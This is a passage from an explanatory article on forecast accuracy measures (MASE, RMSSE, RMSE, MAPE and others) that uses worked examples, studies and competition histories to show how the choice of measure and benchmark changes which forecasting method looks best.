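A seasonal divisor can cause the opposite error. On a monthly random walk with no seasonal pattern, the typical change over 12 months is √12 times the change over one month. With a 12-month divisor, copying last month's value therefore gives a MASE of 0.29, which looks like a large improvement on the benchmark. At the growing depot, switching from a one-day to a one-week divisor lowers the trend line's RMSSE from 0.70 to 0.50, and a one-year divisor would lower it to 0.014. The score still doesn't depend on the length of the test, but a longer lag makes the divisor larger because it includes more of the trend's growth.

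A strongly seasonal series, however, needs the seasonal divisor. Suppose the ice-cream shop's yearly wave of 20 litres is measured monthly, with noise of 5 litres. A forecaster who knows only the usual seasonal pattern scores 0.71 when the divisor is the error from repeating the value for the same month last year, but 0.49 when it is the error from repeating last month's value.

Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, found a related effect in 47,992 monthly series, which he sorted by how much information their present values carry about later ones. From the least to the most predictable tenth of the series, the median MASE of exponential smoothing fell from 0.73 to 0.52, as expected, but that of the seasonal naive forecast rose from 0.84 to 1.24. Catt attributes the rise to strongly seasonal series having small year-to-year changes in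 the training data, which makes the divisor in MASE small. Part of the rise may simply come from the 18-month forecast horizon. After the twelfth month, the seasonal naive forecast copies a value from two years earlier, while the divisor only covers changes over one year. On a series with a trend, that alone would double the MASE for those months.

#### A scale that goes out of date

MASE's divisor comes from the training data, so it doesn't reflect later changes in the series. If the steps of a random walk double in size after training, the naive forecast's one-step MASE rises from 1 to 2, even though that forecast is still the best possible. If the steps halve, its MASE falls to 0.5 and the forecast looks skilful.

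A level shift at the end of training distorts MASE more when all the forecasts start from that date. If the lodger moves in the next day, a forecast of the household's old level misses by about 120 litres every day. The training divisor is 22.6 litres, so MASE is 5.3. The naive forecast from the same date also scores about 5.3. Relative MAE would be close to 1, which is correct because neither forecast accounted for the lodger. Hewamalage and colleagues show a similar case in which a model's MASE is above 1 even though the model beats the seasonal naive forecast on the test data.

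Prestwich and colleagues mention an objection to MASE that applies even to stationary series. Two series with the same outcomes and forecasts in the test window can have different MASEs if their histories differ.

#### Short training series

A short history makes the divisor a rough estimate. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory measured how rough in *Foundation or Formula?* (October 2026), a study of TimesFM-3, a pre-trained forecasting network that Google had released at the end of August. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 200 repetitions for each process and length, so they could see how much the divisor varied between series that differed only by chance.

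With 24 months of seasonal data, the MASE divisor is an average of only 12 year-on-year changes. On data from a seasonal ARIMA process, the divisor's standard deviation across repetitions was 33% of its mean. The same forecast error could therefore give a MASE of 1.5 on a series whose divisor is one standard deviation below average, and 0.75 on a series whose divisor is one standard deviation above. Twelve independent, normally distributed changes would give about 22%, so the correlation between neighbouring changes probably explains the rest. With 200 months of data, the divisor's standard deviation fell to 9% of its mean.

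On data from an exponential-smoothing process with trend and seasons, it stayed between 34% and 44% at every length, probably because the slope of the trend in this process is a random walk. The year-on-year changes are therefore also non-stationary, and a longer history doesn't make their average more reliable, just as a longer window doesn't give a more reliable estimate of a random walk's variance.

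Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that the absolute level of MASE is imprecise in these cases, but that comparisons between methods on the same series are much less affected. All the methods share the same divisor, so it can't change their ranking on any one series. It can still change their ranking in an average over many series, because a series whose divisor happens to be small gets more weight.

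#### Flat and intermittent series

MASE and RMSSE are undefined if the training values are all equal, and they become very large if the values are nearly equal. This would happen with the exchange rate of a currency pegged to the dollar throughout the training period.

Spare parts are a more common example, since many sell only a few times a year. If a part sold one unit in 24 months of training data, and not in the first or last month, the naive forecast was off by one unit in two of its 23 predictions, so the divisor is 2/23, or 0.087. A forecast that then misses by one unit a month has a MASE of 11.5. If the part had sold one unit in each of five non-adjacent months between the first and last, the same forecast would score 2.3. Shchur and colleagues checked that none of their 100 tasks had divisors close to zero before they settled on MASE.

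Measures based on absolute errors also have a problem with series that are mostly zeros, whatever the divisor. The constant forecast with the lowest MAE is the median, which is zero for these series. Prestwich and colleagues simulated a product that sells in 20% of periods, nearly always one unit at a time. Always forecasting zero had an MAE of 0.20, against 0.32 for Croston's method, which was designed for such products and estimates the size of sales and the time between them separately. Croston's method had the lower mean squared error, at 0.163 against 0.202. A forecast of zero is useless to a warehouse, so RMSSE is a better choice than MASE for these series.

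The researchers judged each measure by whether it ranked Croston's method above exponential smoothing, and exponential smoothing above a forecast of zero. They assumed this order from the start and admit that others may reject it. Squared error also failed to produce this order reliably when they simulated sales that came in streaks.

### Murphy's combined benchmark

The mean is too weak a benchmark for a random walk, as the naive forecast is for noise. Meteorologists face the same choice. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines a forecast's skill as its accuracy relative to an unskilled reference, such as persistence (the naive forecast) or climatology (the long-run average). Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argued for using the best mixture of the two. He noted that meteorologists had known for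 more than 30 years that the mixture was more accurate than either, but had hardly ever used it as a benchmark.

The algebra is short for a stationary series. Let $\mu$ be the mean, $s^2$ the variance and $\rho$ the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. A mixture that gives the last value a weight of $w$ forecasts $\mu + w(y_t-\mu)$, and its expected squared error is

$$s^2(1 + w^2 - 2w\rho).$$

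Setting $w = 0$ gives the mean forecast, with an error of $s^2$. Setting $w = 1$ gives the naive forecast, with $2s^2(1-\rho)$. The lowest error comes from $w = \rho$, which gives

$$s^2(1-\rho^2).$$

The mixture's error is never higher than that of the mean forecast or the naive forecast. The mixture equals the mean forecast when $\rho$ is 0 and approaches the naive forecast as $\rho$ nears 1.

The table shows how the mixture's one-step-ahead forecasts would score against the two simpler benchmarks. If each value depends on the past only through the previous value, the mixture is the best possible forecast, and anyone can calculate it from two numbers.

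| Correlation between neighbouring values | RMSE relative to the mean | RMSE relative to the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the mean and the naive forecast are equally accurate, and the mixture beats each by 13%. A researcher who compares an elaborate method with both could therefore find a 13% lead when the method has only matched a weighted average. Measured against the mixture, that method would score 1.00, as it would in every other row. Murphy therefore expected many operational weather forecasts to get lower skill scores against the mixture.

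Forecasters have built benchmarks on this principle. Lloyd-Hughes (2004) describes ENSO-CLIPER, a "no skill" control for predictions of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It is the best linear combination of persistence, the recent month-to-month trend and climatology. More sophisticated models must beat it to show any skill.

The weight is harder to get right on non-stationary series, since a random walk has no mean to mix in. A forecaster who estimates the correlation from training data will usually get a value slightly below 1, and the mixture then pulls each forecast towards an old average that is no longer relevant. The plain naive forecast is then the better benchmark. The autoregression in the LSTNet paper may be an example, since its RSE on exchange rates three days ahead was higher than the naive forecast's estimated RSE. It is therefore sensible to report both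 the naive forecast and the mixture, and to compare other methods with the more accurate one.

### Which measures suit which series?

If there is only one series, or all the series share units that matter to the user, RMSE or MAE can be used without a divisor, which avoids most of these problems. For other cases, the table combines the guidelines of Hewamalage and colleagues with the calculations above. "Relative RMSE" means relative to the naive forecast at the same horizon unless another benchmark is listed.

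| Kind of series | Usable measures | Misleading or fragile measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, well above zero | RSE for each series; RMSE relative to Murphy's mixture | Naive-based scores, if read as skill |
| Steady trend | MASE or RMSSE with a one-step divisor; relative RMSE at a short horizon | RSE; WAPE; correlation of levels |
| Growth by a steady percentage | MAPE or log errors, if errors grow with the level | RSE; WAPE; MASE and RMSSE, whose scale goes out of date |
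| Random walk | Relative RMSE; MASE or RMSSE with a divisor for the same horizon | RSE; MAPE; WAPE; correlation of levels |
| Strong seasons | MASE or RMSSE with a seasonal divisor; RMSE relative to the seasonal naive forecast | MAPE; one-step naive divisors |
| Level shift at the origin or during the test | Relative RMSE | RSE; WAPE; MASE and RMSSE from a fixed origin |
| Volatility that changes after training | Relative RMSE | MASE and RMSSE |
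| Mostly zeros | RMSSE, if the training data contain enough sales; relative RMSE | MAPE; sMAPE; ratios for single dates; MASE and other measures based on absolute errors |
| Almost constant in training | RMSE or MAE in original units; ranks | MASE and RMSSE |

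## Why do forecasters disagree about which accuracy measure to trust?

Forecasters who agree about trends and random walks still choose different measures, largely because they use them for different purposes, and a measure that suits one purpose can be misleading for another. A researcher comparing methods on thousands of series wants a ranking that would also be right for other series, while a shop ordering stock wants forecasts that keep its costs down.

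### Does the ranking hold up on other series?

In 1982 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. The economist Arnold Zellner later claimed that its Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. The statistician Chris Chatfield then found that just five of the series almost entirely determined the RMSE ranking.

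In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy tested six measures for this weakness. They split 90 annual series from the M-competition into five groups of 18, ranked 11 forecasting methods within each group, and correlated the rankings from each pair of groups. If a measure is reliable, the rankings should be similar and the correlations close to 1. They repeated the test with 101 quarterly series, 13 methods and longer horizons.

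| Measure | Annual series, one year ahead | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Median percentage error | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Mean percentage error (MAPE) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of errors relative to the naive forecast | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Median of errors relative to the naive forecast | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Share of series on which the method beats the naive forecast | 0.82 | 0.70 |

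They made one forecast per series at each horizon, so their RMSE combined squared errors from series in different units. Pooled RSE ranks methods in the same order as RMSE, so it would have been just as unreliable here.

Mixing the units probably did more damage than squaring the errors. Theil's U2 also squares errors, but compares them with the naive forecast's errors within each series. On the 90 annual series, its ranking of the methods correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from the equivalent measure based on absolute errors.

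Armstrong and Collopy estimated that RMSE would need 170 series to be as reliable as the share of wins was with 18. Their calculation is doubtful because they entered the number of series into a significance formula that requires the number of methods ranked. But the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliability increases with test length, gives about 230 series, so their conclusion that RMSE needs many more series still holds.

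Reliability alone does not show that a measure is good, because ranking the methods alphabetically would give a correlation of 1 every time. The researchers therefore also checked whether the measures agreed with one another. With 18 series, the average correlation between two measures' rankings was only 0.34, and RMSE and the median relative error tended to rank methods in opposite orders (−0.31). With all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68, and the correlation between RMSE and the median relative error rose to 0.79. Much of the disagreement between measures therefore came from having too few series.

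According to Madden (2005), Robert Fildes published a second study the same year, using 263 telecommunications series. He forecast each series from several origins instead of one, and recommended a geometric mean of squared errors relative to those of another method. Both studies rejected raw mean squared error for comparisons across series. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) later advised forecasters not to use R² or mean squared error.

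The journal printed commentaries on both studies together with a reply, Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). One commentator, Dennis Ahlburg, had checked 17 papers on population forecasts and found that none justified its choice of measure. He and Fildes objected to treating agreement between measures as a virtue. Fildes wrote that if an absolute and a percentage error rank two methods differently, the researcher should report the disagreement because it reveals something about the data.

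Patrick Thompson questioned whether anyone could generalise from the M-competition, because its organisers had not drawn the series at random from a wider population. Armstrong and Collopy replied that such research would have little point if its results applied only to the series tested, and that their conclusions about forecasting methods had held on four other data sets.

### The argument over MASE

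By 2006 the emphasis had moved from reliability to whether a measure gives a usable number. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* rejected every measure used in the M-competition and its successor M3, as well as those recommended in the 1992 studies, mostly because they can become infinite or undefined on ordinary data. It also left out the share of wins, the most reliable measure in 1992, because that measure ignores the size of the errors. The paper called MASE the best measure available.

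Davydenko and Fildes objected that MASE favours the benchmark because it takes an arithmetic average over series. They proposed a geometric mean of MAE ratios instead.

Their sales data show how much this matters in practice. The table, calculated from their results, gives the change in error after the manufacturer's staff adjusted the computer's forecasts. A minus sign means the adjustments reduced the error.

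| Measure | Upward adjustments | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error (MAPE) | +58% | +19% |
| Mean absolute error divided by mean sales | +14% | +3% |
| MASE | 0% | −6% |
| Geometric mean of MAE ratios | −4% | −10% |
| Geometric mean of single-date ratios | −7% | −14% |
| Median percentage error | −19% | −20% |

For all adjustments combined, MASE and the geometric mean of MAE ratios both show that the staff improved the forecasts, though by different amounts. The mean and median percentage errors give opposite results on whether the adjustments helped, because the largest errors heavily affect the mean while their size doesn't affect the median. In this company, the choice between the mean and the median mattered far more than the choice between the other two measures.

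In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues use something from both sides, with MASE within each task and a geometric mean across tasks.

### The best forecast depends on the measure

Forecasters can also disagree when they have only one series. Suppose a florist sells 10, 20, 30, 60 or 180 bouquets a day, with each number equally likely and no way to predict which it will be. An unsold bouquet costs £1, and turning a customer away costs £9. The table shows four constant forecasts, and the florist orders exactly the number forecast.

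| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74.0 | 44 | 58% | £380 |
| 30 | 69.1 | 42 | 77% | £330 |
| 60 | 62.3 | 48 | 173% | £240 |
| 180 | 135.2 | 120 | 640% | £120 |

Each forecast has the lowest error in one column. The mean, 60, has the lowest RMSE, and the median, 30, has the lowest MAE. If the florist raises the forecast by one bouquet, the absolute error grows by one on days when sales are below the forecast and shrinks by one on days when they are above it. The forecast with the lowest MAE therefore has as many outcomes above it as below. MAPE gives low-sales days extra weight, which lowers its best forecast to 20.

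Dividing by a constant doesn't change which forecast is best, so RSE favours the mean and MASE favours the median. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued that anyone who asks for a point forecast should specify in advance either the measure that will score it or the statistic they want, such as the mean. Stephan Kolassa made a similar argument in 2020. No single set of forecasts can do as well as possible on two measures that favour different statistics.

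A comparison can be unfair when the models are trained to minimise different errors. Some researchers train only their own network to minimise absolute error, train the competing models to minimise squared error, and then score them all by mean absolute error (MAE). On skewed data, this gives the new network an advantage that has nothing to do with its design.

When outcomes are spread symmetrically around their mean, the mean and median are equal and this reason for disagreement disappears. This is true of random walks with symmetric steps, so skewness is unlikely to explain much of the dispute over exchange rates. Skewness matters a great deal for sales of slow-moving products.

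### Accuracy and usefulness

The florist should order 180 bouquets, although that forecast is by far the worst on all three accuracy measures. Each extra bouquet costs £1 if it stays unsold and saves £9 if a customer wants it, so it is worth ordering whenever the chance of selling it is above 10%. Sales reach 180 on 20% of days, so the 180th is worth ordering. The order with the lowest expected cost is the 90th percentile of sales, which a forecaster who reports only a mean or a median doesn't provide.

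Ebrahim and colleagues show how relying on the wrong measure can affect a retailer's stock. They simulated a product that sells in about 30% of periods, five units at a time on average, and scored forecasts for the next 12 periods. The last column of the table shows the sum of the shortages at the end of every period, measured in periods of average demand. The ranges cover four lengths of sales history.

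| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Accumulated shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 | 81–91 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 | 74–81 |
| TimesFM-3, average of nine percentiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 | 4–10 |
| Average of past sales | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 | 3–13 |

Always forecasting zero gives the best MASE and the largest shortage. A retailer who ordered nothing would fall behind by another period's demand each period, so the expected total shortage over 12 periods is 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 periods' worth of demand, close to the simulated figures. TimesFM-3, Google's pre-trained network, has a MASE 22% to 26% lower than the best general-purpose classical method, but does worse on RMSSE at every length of history.

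Both TimesFM-3 rows come from the same predictions. The network gives nine percentiles for each period, from the 10th to the 90th, and its usual forecast is the median. Ebrahim and colleagues averaged all nine instead, and the network's RMSSE became about as good as that of forecasting the average of past sales. Its poor RMSSE had come from reporting the median. Its good MASE was not evidence of skill, since a forecast of zero had an even better MASE.

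Relative measures can be especially poor guides to what forecast errors cost. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* points out that they treat a cut in error from 40 units to 20 as equal to a cut from 10 to 5, although the first may save four times as much money. The paper rates RMSE "good" for its relationship to decisions but "poor" for reliability, and it rates the geometric and median relative errors poor for their relationship to decisions.

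Traders judge forecasts differently because they can profit from one with large errors if it gets the direction right. Suppose a share's daily returns are +3%, −1%, +2% and −2%. A forecast of no change has an RMSE of 2.1 percentage points and gives no reason to trade. Another forecaster predicts +9%, −5%, +8% and −6%. The RMSE is 5.1 points, but every direction is right, so a trader who follows the forecasts gains 8 points before costs. The forecast with the larger RMSE is more profitable, which is an example of the mean squared prediction error paradox.

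Profit isn't a simple replacement for accuracy either. Stephen Taylor, commenting on the 1992 studies from a finance perspective, wrote that researchers normally support a serious forecasting claim by evaluating its consequences for people in the market. That involves the risk of a whole portfolio as well as its return. He also thought it dubious to exclude extreme errors, because sudden price changes are real and have important consequences.

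Companies often use accuracy because it is easy to calculate. Davydenko and Fildes accept that it is only indirectly linked to supply-chain performance. They cite a survey in which just 55% of companies believed their forecasts were formally evaluated.

### What competitions and benchmarks chose

Organisers of large forecasting comparisons have changed their scoring rules several times.

| Comparison | Main scores for point forecasts | Forecast favoured on skewed data |
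|---|---|---|
| M-competition, 1982 | MAPE | Below the median |
| M3, 2000 | sMAPE, with medians and ranks | No single statistic |
| M4, 2018 | sMAPE and MASE, averaged | No single statistic |
| M5, 2020 | RMSSE, weighted by sales value | Mean |
| GIFT-Eval, 2024 | MASE | Median |
| fev-bench, 2025 | MASE | Median |
| Long-horizon neural network papers | MSE and MAE on standardised data | Mean for MSE, median for MAE |

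One of the M-competition's main conclusions was that the ranking of forecasting methods depends on the accuracy measure. In *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998) found that the competition's major conclusions also held for telecommunications data, although those series resembled one another much more closely than the competition's did.

The choice of measure did not change the winner of M4, but it did affect the places below. Slawek Smyl's combination of exponential smoothing and a neural network came first on both parts of the score, with a sMAPE of 11.37% and a MASE of 1.536. The official runner-up had a sMAPE of 11.72% and a MASE of 1.551. The third-placed entry would have been second on MASE alone, with 1.547, and the fourth-placed entry would have been second on sMAPE alone, with 11.70%. The gaps between these three entries are too small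 to matter much to a user.

M5 used Walmart sales data, in which many products sell nothing on most days. Its organisers chose squared errors because absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero. That choice could have changed the winner, since always forecasting zero has the lowest MASE but nearly the highest RMSSE in the simulation above.

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench also score probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of percentiles instead of one number. For the percentile $q$, written as a fraction, the quantile loss of a forecast $f$ is proportional to

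$$\max\{q(y-f),\; (1-q)(f-y)\}.$$

At $q = 0.9$, a shortfall of one bouquet counts nine times as much as a surplus of one, which matches the florist's costs. Shchur and colleagues average this loss over nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, so one score covers users for whom a shortage costs anywhere from one ninth as much as a surplus to nine times as much. The florist and a shop with the opposite costs can use the same forecast and take different percentiles from it.

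Scaled quantile loss divides the quantile loss for each series by MASE's divisor. GIFT-Eval uses weighted quantile loss, in which large series count for more. The two losses differ in the same way as MASE and WAPE, so the earlier dispute about scale applies to them too.

To check how much a lead depends on the choice of tasks, they draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculate each pairwise comparison. They do this 1,000 times. This is a modern version of the 1992 reliability test, and Thompson's objection still applies, because resampling the same tasks can't show how the comparisons would turn out on kinds of series the benchmark leaves out.

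Researchers working on long horizons have mostly used MSE and MAE. *MSAR* (2026), which introduces a method for forecasting at several time resolutions, reports both on electricity, exchange-rate, traffic and weather data, among others. It averages each score over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, so the longest horizon has a lot of influence on the average when errors grow quickly. For the naive forecast of exchange rates, the 720-day error makes up 61% of the total across the four horizons.

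The improvements are also often small. On electricity use, adding MSAR's method to five existing networks changes their average MSE by −4% to +2%. Bergmeir (2023), in *Common Pitfalls and Better Practices in Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, attributes poor evaluation in machine-learning papers partly to data scientists who have no special training in forecasting and may not know its pitfalls.

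### Preparing the data can matter more than the measure

Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models*, kept MASE as the main measure and varied how they prepared the data. They ran about 5.1 million experiments, testing 11 methods on about 29,000 M4 series with 16 combinations of four optional steps: stabilising the variance, removing seasonality by differencing, forecasting changes instead of levels, and standardising.

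The first two columns below rank the methods on the same forecasts, made without any preparation, one by average MASE and the other by average rank across series. The last column uses whichever of the 16 combinations turned out best for each series.

| Method | Unprepared, by average MASE | Unprepared, by average rank | Changes instead of levels, by average rank | Best preparation in hindsight, by average rank |
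|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta (a statistical method) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| ARIMA | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| TimesNet (a neural network) | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Linear regression | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| N-BEATS (a neural network) | 9 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Simple neural network | 10 | 10 | 7= | 1 |
| Informer | 11 | 11 | 7= | 2 |

Ranking the 11 methods by average rank instead of average MASE changes their order only a little, and the two orders have a correlation of 0.89. When the methods forecast changes instead of levels, their ranking has a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking on unprepared data. Choosing the best preparation for each series lowers that correlation to −0.67, which means the order is largely reversed.

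Galindo Padilha and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks favour methods with built-in ways of handling non-stationary data. ARIMA, for example, can difference a series itself, but the researcher has to difference it before using linear regression. In the column for changes, linear regression rises from sixth to second, which supports their conclusion.

The last column is weaker evidence because no forecaster could know in advance which of 16 preparations would turn out best on the test data. Choosing afterwards also helps erratic methods more than steady ones, because the best of 16 very different results can be good by luck. This may partly explain why Informer finishes second despite an average MASE of 107 on unprepared data. In addition, 24,000 of the series are quarterly, so the results are less informative about daily and hourly data.

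### Shape and timing

RMSE and MAE do not depend on the order of the errors. Suppose daily demand for electricity is 10 units except for one day at 20. A forecast that puts the peak one day late is wrong by 10 units on two days, while a flat forecast of 10 is wrong by 10 units on only one. The flat forecast scores better on both measures, although it gives no warning of the peak.

Dynamic time warping, an older measure of similarity, stretches and compresses time to line up two curves before comparing them, so it would give the late forecast a perfect score. This suits someone studying the shape of demand, but not a power company that must have enough generators running on the right day.

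Scoring changes instead of levels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster is 2 units too low on both days of a two-day forecast, and another is 1 unit too low on the first day and 1 unit too high on the second. The squared errors for levels add up to 8 for the first forecaster and 2 for the second. For daily changes, counting from the last known value, they add up to 4 and 5. The first forecaster got the level wrong on both days but predicted the second day's change exactly.

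In 1993 the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry proposed a measure that accounts for how errors at different horizons move together, so it ranks forecasts the same way whether they are expressed as levels or changes. Armstrong and Fildes replied in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* that this property alone did not justify choosing a measure, and that Clements and Hendry had ignored other important criteria.

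Ngo, Chamli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Overlay dx* that traditional measures miss the timing of predictions. They instead draw a band around the outcomes and count the share of forecasts that fall inside it. They repeat this for increasingly narrow bands and use the area under the resulting curve as the score, with 1 as the best possible value. But shuffling the days while keeping each forecast paired with its outcome leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't depend on timing either.

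The widest band extends half the range of the test outcomes, $R$, above and below each outcome. If no error is larger than $R$ and the bands shrink to zero in small steps, the area works out as

$$1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{R}.$$

Their air pollution results fit this formula. For five of the methods, the reported MAE and score imply an $R$ between 487 and 493. A sixth method has a slightly higher score than the formula would give.

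On a single test set, the new score therefore usually ranks methods in the same order as MAE. Its divisor has the same weakness as RSE's, because a trend or a random walk widens the range of the outcomes. Over 1,200 days, the forecaster who knows the underlying line would score about 0.76 at the steady parcel depot and 0.99 at the growing one, even though the errors are equally large. A forecaster who copies the last value each day of a 1,518-day random walk would score about 0.97.

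### One measure or several?

In a commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy's reply, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy called the search for a single best measure "doomed to failure". They wanted forecasters to study the whole joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes (how often each forecast occurs with each outcome) and to summarise different parts of it with several measures. They thought adding MAE and MAPE to RMSE would not be enough, because all three measure overall accuracy in slightly different ways. Bias, spread and correlation are more useful for finding what is wrong with a forecast and how to improve it.

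Armstrong and Collopy doubted that more information would lead to better decisions. While developing a forecasting system, they had made about 500 runs over three years and examined six error measures, which already gave them several thousand summary statistics to compare. They also warned that people with many measures to choose from may pick the ones that confirm what they already believe. They cited the M-competition researchers, who had used different measures to support their own positions in the debate that followed. Armstrong and Collopy recommended choosing a measure in advance and justifying the choice. Fildes agreed with Winkler and Murphy in principle but thought most business series were too short to study the whole distribution.

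The two sides disagreed partly because they had different tasks in mind. A forecaster trying to improve one method benefits from several measures, as at the bakery, where a high correlation and a mediocre RSE together indicated errors in level and spread. Someone choosing the best of many methods has more reason to settle on one measure beforehand, because each extra measure gives a favoured method another chance to come first.

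Reporting several measures helps only if they don't share the same weakness. RSE and CORR both give good scores to forecasts that copy the last value of a random walk, so reporting both protects against this weakness no better than reporting either alone.
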